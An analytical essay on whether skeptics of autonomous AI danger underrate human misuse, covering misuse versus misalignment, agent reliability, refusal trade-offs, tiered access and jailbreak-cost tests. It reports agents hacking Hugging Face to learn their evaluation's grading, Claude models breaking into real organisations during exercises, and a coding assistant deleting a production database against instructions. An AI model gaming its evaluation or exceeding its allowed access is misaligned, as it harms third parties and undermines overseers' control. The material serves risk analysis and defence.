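# How Skeptics of Dangerous AI Agents Assess Misuse by Humans

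## The critics, their claim about AI agents, and what counts as misuse

Artificial intelligence could do great harm if people lose control of a powerful system, or if they keep control of it and use it as a weapon. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists both as general worries among experts. The best-known disagreements are about loss of control, which several prominent researchers are not worried about. These agency skeptics doubt that current AI methods will soon produce autonomous systems able to cause catastrophe by pursuing their own goals. They may be right, but that would tell us little about what a terrorist could do with the same technology.

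### What each critic denies

The fullest statement of the skeptical position is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Kapoor is a PhD candidate there. In their normal-technology view, AI belongs with electricity and the internet, general-purpose technologies that changed a great deal over decades while people and institutions stayed in charge. Thompson (2026) points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they never claimed AI was boring or unimportant.

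Their argument begins with the word "superintelligence", which they call "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They say intelligence has no good definition that works across species, let alone a single scale on which a machine could rank far above us. They focus instead on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, which humans have always gained by using tools. So they think an advanced AI should be compared with a person equipped with AI. They expect relatively few real-world tasks to be like chess, where the machine alone far outperforms humans.

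Narayanan and Kapoor think AI capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely, but they dispute the argument that growing capability gives AI systems power and that powerful systems then slip out of control. They think people can stop capability from turning into dangerous power through auditing, monitoring, restricted access and the ordinary caution of organisations, which try a system on small jobs before trusting it with large ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals, its owners shut it down and redesign it, so it never gets to make important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research could help to find out.

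The critics' claim is conditional. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Asterisk article they wrote with forecasters who expect much faster change, they granted that things would not be normal if anyone developed and deployed "strong AGI" within a decade. The article defines this as artificial general intelligence that can learn, adapt, operate autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything humans can do, faster and cheaper. The critics don't expect strong AGI to come out of a laboratory, because they think it would take a long feedback loop with the real world, which would set the pace of development.

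Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus instead criticise the underlying technology, the large language model (LLM), which learns from huge amounts of text and is the kind of system behind ChatGPT. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was chief AI scientist at Meta before founding a company, AMI Labs. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS". He favours "world models", systems that learn from video, audio and other messy data to predict the effects of actions and use those predictions to plan. As evidence, he said at Davos in January that LLMs can pass the bar exam and write code, yet we have no domestic robots (Fortune, 2026). AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion, so LeCun has a financial interest in the LLM route failing, as LLM companies do in its success.

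LeCun is calm partly because he doubts LLMs and partly because he thinks intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. In TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, he says this desire evolved in social, hierarchical species, and he gives the orangutan as an example of an intelligent animal without it. He also thinks engineers can hard-wire guardrails into an advanced system's objectives. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that he is still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

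Marcus, whom Futurism describes as a New York University cognitive scientist emeritus and prominent AI critic, agrees with LeCun about LLMs but is much less calm about the technology in general. In his March 2023 post *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he took up LeCun's image of LLMs as an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. When a former Anthropic employee warned on television in September 2026 that humanity might be gone in five years, Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that machines are not trying to take over the world and won't be any time soon. In the same post he presumes that superintelligence will come eventually, which puts him at odds with Narayanan and Kapoor over whether the idea makes sense. Later that month he appeared in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), whose title gives his position.

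Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer and emeritus professor at Berkeley, is skeptical in a different way. When Cerf (2026) suggested in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that Jordan had long thought the concept of superintelligence absurd, Jordan corrected him, calling it "a science-fiction term" rather than absurd.

The critics do not all make the same claim. Some argue that LLMs will not become general intelligence, which is a claim about a method, while others argue that people will keep control of AI, which is a claim about society. Someone could accept the first claim and still fear whatever replaces LLMs, or expect LLMs to become very capable and still trust institutions to cope. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument for slow social impact would hold however quickly AI methods improved. A surprisingly capable new model would therefore be harder for Marcus and LeCun to explain,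 but it would not challenge the normal-technology view, at least not directly.

### What AI can do in late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out how unfamiliar environments operate. With different supporting software, it scored 99% and beat human performance on 96% of the levels. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it impressive. He was pleased that it builds explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he has urged for nearly a decade. But he did not accept the score as proof of AGI, and he suspected that the model would still struggle with open-ended real-world tasks.

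LeCun now makes exceptions too. He told a Seoul audience in October that AI takeover is science fiction, and that current AI reproduces knowledge humanity already has, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Software is a large exception for anyone thinking about misuse, because it is what hackers attack.

AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks by themselves, have already attacked a company without anyone telling them to. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, took this and similar incidents as a reason to revise some of their views. They concluded that they had been too confident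 that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed how "jagged" AI is, excellent in some domains and poor in others, and so underestimated how fast it could improve at something like hacking. They now call cyberoffence an urgent risk, but still deny that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic.

The critics' older remarks about capability should therefore be read with their dates in mind. For example, the 2025 statement in Asterisk predicted that AI short of strong AGI would mostly function as a tool and could not operate autonomously for long periods. That no longer describes the best agents, but it doesn't settle whether the skeptics' broader arguments are equally outdated.

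### Who intends the harm

The simplest way to sort AI harms is to ask whether anybody meant them.

Misuse is harm that a person or organisation deliberately uses AI to cause. The Knight essay's example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to gain access to someone's account. The attacker has an AI system search social media for personal details, identify promising targets among a large company's employees and write each of them a persuasive message. The attacker, not the software, intends the harm. Most misuse is similarly undramatic. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) lists phishing, nonconsensual deepfake pornography and disinformation among harms already under way, along with a wave of hacks that some people have named "Black October". Governments as well as criminals can misuse AI, though Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their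 2025 analysis.

Misalignment is an AI system acting against the intent of its developer or user, with no ill-intentioned human involved. In the usual example, developers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The agent learned to circle one area forever, hitting the same targets, instead of heading for the finish line. The scoring rewarded this behavior even though the developers didn't want it.

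In an accident, nobody intends harm, and the system fails at its job. Epic, a company that makes software for hospitals, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which comes too late for a tool meant to warn doctors before they start treatment.

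Accidents and misalignment are hard to tell apart, and the Hugging Face break-in is a borderline case. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked and that the "sandboxes", the sealed environments meant to hold them, were leaky. On that account, the break-in was an accident caused by bad engineering. Many AI safety researchers treat it as misalignment. Kapoor and Narayanan see both kinds of failure but consider it primarily a security problem. Nobody calls it misuse, since no human wanted Hugging Face hacked. But a criminal with agents that capable could order a break-in without needing them to misbehave.

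### Capability, generality and autonomy

That possibility is easy to miss when a single word such as "intelligence" covers several properties that can come apart.

A narrow capability is high skill in one domain, regardless of what else the system can do. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, beats every human at the game but can't write a letter. Generality is breadth. Narayanan and Kapoor measure it by how little effort it takes to get a computer to do a new task. LLMs do well by this measure because they make it almost trivial to build a translation program, which used to be a serious project. Autonomy is acting without a person approving each step, and a system can have it without being broad or very clever. High-frequency trading programs can only trade, but they buy and sell far faster than anyone could supervise, and they probably played a part in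 the 2010 Flash Crash in financial markets.

None of the three amounts to having goals of one's own, which is what agency skeptics mainly doubt. A person who intends harm can supply the goal. For some attacks, one narrow capability might be enough if it is the one the attacker lacked.

### What AI adds, and how bad it could get

Someone who does harm with AI might have managed it with a search engine and a textbook, so AI did not necessarily make the harm possible. Uplift and marginal risk are two terms for what AI adds. Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with other available tools. Marginal risk is the risk AI adds beyond what existing technology already allows. Marginal risk concerns damage in the world rather than a person's abilities, so it can differ widely from uplift.

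Some invented numbers show how uplift differs from marginal risk. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain fraud, 2% of them succeed using ordinary tools, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If a chatbot raises the success rate to 3%, the uplift is one percentage point and the marginal risk is $10 million a year. If the chatbot also leads another 1,000 people to try, the expected damage rises to $60 million and the marginal risk to $40 million, though the uplift to each fraudster is still one percentage point. Conversely, a chatbot that makes every fraudster far more fluent adds almost nothing to the damage if the banks block the transfers anyway.

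A catastrophe is very large harm short of human extinction. Researchers set the lower boundary at different levels, such as 100,000 or one million deaths, so a forecast of catastrophe is hard to interpret without knowing its threshold. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The covid-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people, was a catastrophe but came nowhere near being an existential one. Popular talk of "doom" does not separate these outcomes. Axios notes that some people use the word to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

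LeCun is not worried about AI wiping out humanity, and Marcus says it will not kill everyone by 2030. Both could be right even if somebody used AI to help start a pandemic that killed ten million people. Marcus recognized this in his 2023 post, where he imagined terrorists using LLMs to set off a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than covid-19, and thought that many, many people could die even if humanity survived. He focused on power, which in practice often means access, since one idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world with very modest intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they worry more about people using AI for their own ends, including terrorism and cyberwarfare, than about superintelligence. If an AI can be dangerous without wanting anything, doubts about its agency may not be very reassuring.

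## What follows about misuse if dangerous AI agents are unlikely

It is tempting to go from "AI agents are unlikely to turn on us" to "AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe". Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. An AI catastrophe would come either from AI systems pursuing harmful goals of their own or from people using AI to do harm.
2. Current methods are unlikely to produce AI systems with harmful goals of their own any time soon.
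3. People using AI to do harm are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Therefore, AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe any time soon.

The agency skeptics' best-known arguments support the claim about goals. The claim that misuse will contribute little needs separate support, and it is easy to leave out without noticing. Strictly speaking, the argument also needs a premise about accidents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 experts, lists AI system failure as a route to mass harm alongside malicious people and misaligned AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also separates malicious use from malfunctions.

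*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast made about AI, and found that 76% of the conclusions depended on at least one premise the speaker never stated. Eight guests gave some version of the argument that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, that the harm they do comes from human decisions, and that the danger to civilisation therefore comes from human misuse. The study lists this among the arguments for optimism about existential risk. But we can know where a danger comes from without knowing how big it is. To be optimistic, the speakers must also think that misuse won't do enormous damage, or that even enormous damage would fall short of extinction. The point about extinction is quite plausible, but misuse could still kill millions of people without causing extinction.

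The leading critics mostly avoid this mistake. Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor all worry about terrorists using AI. In the podcast interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, LeCun argued that AI-assisted bioweapons and mass persuasion are manageable because countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. He may be wrong about that, but his argument doesn't depend on dangerous AI agents being unlikely.

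### An example with invented numbers

Suppose there is a 5% chance that misaligned AI kills at least a million people in the next twenty years, and a 2% chance that people using AI do so. (These figures are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.) If the two are independent, the chance that neither happens is 0.95 × 0.98, or 93.1%, so the chance that at least one happens is 6.9%.

Now suppose a skeptic convinces us that the misalignment risk is only 0.1% rather than 5%. With the misuse risk still at 2%, the total falls to 1 − (0.999 × 0.98), or about 2.1%, nearly all of it misuse. The total has dropped by only about 70%, and no further argument about misaligned agents could bring it below 2%. If the misuse risk had been 0.01%, the same argument would have cut the total from about 5% to about 0.1%, and the skeptic's conclusion would have followed.

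This calculation assumes that the misuse risk stays at 2% when we change our minds about misalignment. Whether that is right depends on why we changed our minds.

| What we come to believe | Misalignment | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both risks are substantial | 5% | 2% | 6.9% |
| AI won't develop harmful goals | 0.1% | 2% | 2.1% |
| AI isn't capable of much | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| AI will reliably do as it's told | 0.1% | 3% | 3.1% |

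There is an argument for the last row. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), the techniques that make AI follow its developers' wishes can also increase the risk of misuse. How much they increase it depends on the technique and on who has access to it. Somebody who steals a model's weights, for example, could use these techniques to make the model serve their own purposes.

An argument that dangerous AI agents are unlikely justifies a lower estimate of the risk of misuse only if its reasons also apply to a person using AI. This is true whatever the exact probabilities are, and Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all probabilities of this kind.

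### Doubts about goals and general intelligence

LeCun's argument that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate has no bearing on misuse, because the attacker already wants to do harm. If anything, a docile AI is more useful to an attacker. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a schematic formula in which a user's effective capability depends on the user's own capability, the AI's capability and their outside access. The formula has no term for what the AI wants, though it allows for the possibility that an unreliable assistant could leave the user worse off.

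LeCun also thinks engineers can hard-wire guardrails into an AI's objectives. That would help against misuse if attackers couldn't remove them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that anyone who has a model's weights can often remove its safeguards with some extra training. So guardrails are much better at preventing misuse when the attacker has to go through the developer's service than when the model is open-weight or stolen.

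The claim that LLMs will never amount to general intelligence is reassuring only about attacks that need abilities LLMs lack. The absence of domestic robots, which LeCun cites, is relevant to an attack that requires skilled hands in a laboratory, but not to hacking. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser by April 2026. An attacker can also make up for some of the AI's weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor sensibly propose comparing advanced AI with people equipped with AI, but those people can include terrorists.

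### Doubts about reliability

An agent that completes a task once may fail at it the next time. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap and consider it a major obstacle to useful agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that over 18 months of new releases, accuracy improved steadily but reliability improved only modestly. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers 24 months of models, shows much the same. In *New Paper*, a post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that unreliability will matter in unattended, high-stakes work until agents are right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time.

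Attackers can often manage with far less reliability. A footnote in the study distinguishes between succeeding at least once in *k* attempts and succeeding in all *k*. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*. For example, again using invented success rates, an agent that handles 90% of refund requests correctly has a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 without a mistake. An agent that breaks into only 10% of its targets has a 99.5% chance of getting into at least one out of 50. An attacker can therefore benefit from an agent much less reliable than the refund agent, which the company would still have to supervise.

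*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes a similar argument about scale. Agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, so they can be worth using for an attacker even if many attempts fail. Some failures that would be serious for a business also wouldn't bother an attacker. For example, in July 2025 a coding assistant made by Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes, a result that someone trying to cause damage would want.

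Still, unreliability gives some protection. Real attempts aren't independent, since an agent that lacks a necessary skill will fail 50 times in the same way. Failed attempts may also alert the victim or the police. Researchers have barely measured how consistently AI attackers succeed. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 runs, notes that earlier work typically used 1 to 10 runs per model. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their tests, so their scores don't measure attackers' consistency either.

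Repeated attempts can make up for an unreliable AI only if each attempt takes little time and material and the attacker can tell which ones succeeded. A hacker finds out quickly whether a stolen password opens an account. Someone following a chatbot's instructions in a laboratory might spend weeks and scarce materials on an experiment that went wrong on the first day. The chatbot may not be much help in noticing the mistake. Rabanser and colleagues found that, on one of the two benchmarks they used, most models couldn't distinguish their correct answers from their incorrect ones better than chance. Doubts about reliability should therefore lower our estimate of the risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism considerably more than that of AI-assisted hacking.

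### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will cause sudden economic upheaval, largely because organisations change slowly. Electric generators did little for productivity for nearly 40 years because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to follow a similar course and wrote that its risks, like its benefits, arise mainly from deployment. A reader could easily conclude that the harm will also arrive slowly.

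In a 2026 reply to Thompson, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse therefore doesn't rely on slow adoption, as their argument about jobs does. It depends on the offence-defence balance and on society's ability to build resilience, mostly through protections outside the AI model. They admit that AI might upset that balance in cybersecurity, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. Slow adoption could even make things worse, because institutions such as hospitals would also be slow to adopt defences.

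Like other organisations, intelligence services and criminal gangs need some time to change their habits, but they don't seem to need decades. In November 2025, Anthropic documented a suspected state-sponsored group using a method of running largely automated attacks. By September 2026, according to the company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

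Organisations try out an AI system on small jobs before trusting it with big ones, but this does little to prevent misuse because it weeds out only systems that disobey or misunderstand their owners. For example, the owners of Narayanan and Kapoor's paperclip robot would shut it down for stealing, but a thief who had told it to steal would keep it.

### Hard cases

Intent decides whether something counts as misuse, and we can't always infer it from what the AI did. Definitions of misuse also differ. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines it as a user intentionally causing harm with an AI system against the intent of its developer. That would exclude a government that builds an AI system to attack its neighbours. If we want to know how much harm people might do with AI, it makes more sense to count that too.

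A person could misuse a specialised biology model to design a dangerous pathogen, even if the model has no goals, does nothing unless asked and can't hold a conversation. The agency skeptics could be right about everything they say without making this misuse any less likely. If a well-meaning vaccine researcher had asked for the same design and the pathogen had escaped, we would call it an accident rather than misuse. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* thought that such models would pose "massive" risks if they advanced, but this is a single opinion about future systems, and turning a design into a weapon would still take much more work.

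If a person orders an agent to break into a company's network and steal its files, that is also misuse, because the goal came from the person. This holds even if the agent is highly autonomous and works for many hours, choosing each step without asking anybody. Smith (2025) reported a real example in November 2025, when Anthropic said it had thwarted the first documented large-scale cyberattack run predominantly by AI.

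If the agent went on to attack a hospital that its user had never mentioned, the case would combine misuse with misalignment. The two could also combine in a scheme that the AI starts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a scenario in which a misaligned AI recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that criminals can also hijack agents that other people operate, for instance to get at sensitive information. This might look like misalignment to the owner, since the agent is suddenly working against them, but it is misuse because somebody intended it.

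The most difficult case is a model that breaks into real systems while apparently believing that it is taking a test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four such incidents. Its Claude models were doing hacking exercises against fictional targets and had been told that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration gave them access, and they broke into the systems of real organisations. This was not misuse, because people had asked only for a simulated hack and nobody wanted to harm the actual victims.

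In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic leaned towards calling the three incidents it then knew of operational failures rather than misalignment, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It later decided that it had inferred too much about what the models believed from what they said. When researchers re-ran Claude Mythos 5 from various points in its incident, with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model still took offensive actions unless the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that the models' biased reasoning and reckless actions were both forms of misalignment.

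That seems right to me by the test that Google DeepMind's researchers propose. They call a harmful action a mistake if it depends on something in the environment that the AI had no way of knowing, and misalignment if the cause lies in the AI or its training. The misconfiguration was outside the models, but they had evidence of it. Even a sincere belief might not have excused them. The researchers also describe a stock-trading AI that comes to "honestly believe" its conduct is legitimate because its training rewards undetected fraud, and they count this as misalignment.

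Nobody misused AI in these incidents, but they give some idea of what a criminal could do with a similar model. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, and each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

### Misuse that relies on autonomy

Most misuse doesn't need autonomous AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes using AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, though data on how common these uses are is limited. A person can do any of these by asking a model for one thing at a time.

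In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while humans chose the targets and reviewed what was stolen. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable and novel, and says they aren't typical. It also sees only the misuse of its own models, and we don't know how many similar operations failed. Even so, a fair amount of serious misuse evidently now relies on agents that can work alone for long periods.

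If AI agents had stayed less capable than they are now, that would have limited misuse as well as misalignment, as in the table row where AI isn't capable of much. A skeptic who expected agents to stay that limited should now rate the risk of misuse higher, even if they still think rogue agents with their own goals are far-fetched.

The skeptics face a further difficulty, because the two risks in the invented example are probably not independent. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about misalignment depends on the people who deploy AI being careful, but an attacker who removes an agent's safeguards and releases it into other people's networks is not being careful. An increase in misuse could therefore also increase misalignment.

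## The normal-technology argument for stopping misuse outside the model

The obvious way for an AI company to prevent misuse is to train its model to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can never be the main defence. They said so in a 2024 newsletter post, AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, and again in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their argument goes roughly like this:

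1. Whether a capability is harmful depends on the context in which somebody uses it.
2. The model often lacks that context.
3. A model that has to decide without the context will either refuse many innocent requests or help attackers whose requests look innocent.
4. Defences at the places where attacks land, or where attackers get their materials, don't require the model to judge anybody's intentions.
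5. Therefore, the main defences against misuse must lie downstream of the model.

The 2024 post describes jailbreaks, in which users trick models into answering questions they are supposed to refuse, as potentially fixable. It focuses more on misuse that requires no trick because the model is doing exactly what its developer wants, such as writing a good email.

### The phishing example

The Knight essay divides an AI-assisted phishing attack into four steps. The table adds an innocent person who might ask for the same help and a defence that could still stop the attack.

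| Step | Who else might ask | What could still stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scan social media for personal details | A recruiter | Staff who post less about themselves |
| Pick out employees who have revealed a lot | A company checking how exposed its staff are | Security training |
| Write each of them a persuasive message | A marketing department | Email filters and browser warnings |
| Use the stolen passwords to enter accounts | A security firm hired to test the company | Operating-system protections against unauthorised access |

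The steps are an attack because of how they fit together, and that information exists only in the attacker's own program, which passes the results of one step to the next. Even the email may be harmless in itself. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link, with all the malicious content on the linked page, which the model never processes. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that developers can't make a model refuse to write phishing emails without making it refuse to write emails at all.

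The example is weakest at its last step, logging in with somebody else's password. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of the tasks is inherently malicious, but very few people need help with this one, and those with a legitimate reason have the target's permission. A model could refuse without inconveniencing many people, but refusing wouldn't achieve much, since an attacker who already has the password can type it in.

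The example also assumes that the attacker coordinates the steps, but AI did this in many of the operations that Anthropic described in September 2026. An agent that is told to break into a company's accounts, and does the whole job itself, has far more context than a model that writes one email. The attacker can lie about having permission or split the job between several accounts, but splitting it means doing more of the work by hand. So the claim that models lack context is weaker now than it was in early 2025, at least for hacking.

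### Requests with few innocent uses

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful no matter how it is used. They originally included nonconsensual intimate imagery too, but corrected the post when a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person in the picture consented. They still thought it reasonable for companies to refuse to generate any nudes, because users would lose much less than if companies refused to generate any emails.

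This correction means that refusing can be sensible even when the model lacks the context, depending on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the share of requests that come from attackers, *H* the harm prevented by refusing one attacker, and *B* the benefit an innocent user loses when refused. Refusing is worthwhile on average if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

Suppose one in 1,000 requests for a persuasive email comes from a phisher, refusing a phisher prevents $500 of harm, and each innocent user who is refused loses $2 worth of help. (All the numbers here are invented.) Refusing then prevents an average of $0.50 of harm per request and costs about $2, so the model should write the email. Suppose also that one in 1,000 requests for help with making a pathogen more transmissible comes from a terrorist, refusing the terrorist prevents $10 million of expected harm, and each genuine researcher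 who is refused loses $1,000 worth of help. Refusing then prevents an average of $10,000 of harm per request and costs about $1,000. The model should refuse in the second case but not the first, even though it knows equally little about its users in both.

A company has to either answer or refuse, so it can't avoid making some judgement about *p* and *H*, even though Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't trust anyone's estimates of them. A better objection is that *H* should count only the harm the refusal prevents, not all the harm the attack would do. If the terrorist can get the same help from a textbook or another model, *H* is close to zero. According to the 2024 post, information on creating pathogens is readily available, and the hard parts are getting raw materials, culturing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Most questions about those steps are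 ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering to be sure of not helping a bioterrorist.

But "to be sure" is a very high standard. A filter can be useful without blocking every helpful answer if it blocks help with a step the attacker can't manage otherwise. Enhancing a pathogen could be such a step. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask about it, and most of them work for institutions that can vouch for them. So the context argument is convincing for cell culture but much less so for pathogen enhancement, although how much AI adds to a biological attacker's abilities is a separate, empirical question.

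Anthropic makes similar distinctions in cybersecurity. Describing the filters on its model Claude Fable 5, it agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that every security capability has both good and bad uses. Of activities such as developing exploits and testing a network by attacking it, the company writes: "What separates the legitimate case from the harmful one is context". It blocks these activities until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. It also prohibits requests to build ransomware or sabotage a power supply, because it thinks these offer far more to attackers than to defenders. It generally allows people to fix known flaws or analyse malicious software. It prohibits phishing that delivers malicious software, but the cyber filters don't cover scams that involve none, such as a plain persuasive email, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

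### What the developer can know

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose supplying the missing context by telling the model more about its users. A chatbot that could read a user's search history might judge their intentions better, but it would violate the security principle of least privilege, which says that a program should have only the access it needs to do its job. It would also give thieves another way to steal personal data.

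A developer can have context that the model lacks. Someone monitoring an account can review hundreds of requests made over several weeks, while a model deciding whether to refuse usually has only one conversation. AI Snake Oil describes detecting misuse after the fact as far easier than building safety into a model, because human analysts can take their time and sometimes work backwards from an actual attack. The risk of suspension or prosecution may also deter some attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor cautioned in 2024 that developers had published too little for anyone to know how well monitoring worked.

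Monitoring is most useful against criminals who repeat their crimes. A phishing gang that loses its accounts after the first hundred victims can't use them on the next thousand. Monitoring helps against someone planning a single enormous attack only if analysts notice the preparations. They might have months to notice if the attacker is growing a pathogen, but perhaps only hours if an agent is breaking into a network.

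Identity checks come earlier. Applicants to OpenAI's trusted-access programme for biology must prove their identity, their membership of an organisation and their authority to apply on its behalf. Their research purpose must also fit the organisation's mission. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a specialised biology model that has been available worldwide since September, but only to eligible organisations with trusted access. Anthropic has a similar arrangement for hacking. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to a small number of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards.

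If a vaccine researcher and a terrorist type the same question, a model that sees only the question has to answer both or refuse both. Tiered access can give the researcher help and deny it to the terrorist by checking who they are. This addresses the context problem directly, but it isn't a downstream defence, because the check happens before the attacker gets any help. Narayanan and Kapoor's premises therefore support a slightly weaker conclusion than the one they draw. The main defences may need to lie outside the model, but they could be at the point of access rather than at the target.

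Identity checks would clear a malicious employee of an approved laboratory and turn away a talented amateur with no institution. Neither checks nor monitoring can prevent misuse of an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computers, although Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that any company hosting a model for others, open or closed, should have to monitor and report misuse. Even basic facts about users can be hard to establish. When the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the company couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

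### How well the safeguards have worked

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor called refusal training "extremely brittle" and thought it would probably stay that way. Tests of a model's full set of safeguards, which usually includes filters as well as refusal training, now have more mixed results.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI attacked the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions, using several hundred thousand prompts. It looked for "universal" jailbreaks, defined as reusable techniques that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking, and worked out how much an attacker would have to spend to find one. The cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only $24 for Grok's safeguards against cyber misuse. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable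 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

A gap of more than a hundredfold suggests that brittleness depends heavily on how much effort a company makes. That counts only partly against Narayanan and Kapoor's pessimism, because the figures assume an attacker who doesn't try very hard, and $14,000 isn't much money to a government or a successful ransomware gang. The test also used recognisably harmful requests, unlike those in the phishing example, so a model could resist every attack in the test and still write all of the phisher's emails.

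Attackers can also choose which model to use. Strong safeguards on Fable 5 protect the public only to the extent that Fable 5 can do things that models with weaker safeguards can't. Email filters and pathogen screening, however, work the same way whichever model the attacker used.

Fable 5 also shows the drawbacks of strict safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the model's safeguards were stricter than ideal. It had deliberately set the filters to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Even so, Amazon researchers soon found a way around some of the filters, and on June 12, three days after the release, the government imposed its restrictions. Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, so the bypass gave attackers very little they didn't already have. It still trained another filter, which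 stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary coding more often.

The public lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, and the security specialists using Mythos 5 lost access to it for at least two weeks. Worries about hacking also affected OpenAI, which the government asked to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite the episode in their favour, since defenders lost a useful tool because of a fairly minor weakness in one model's safeguards.

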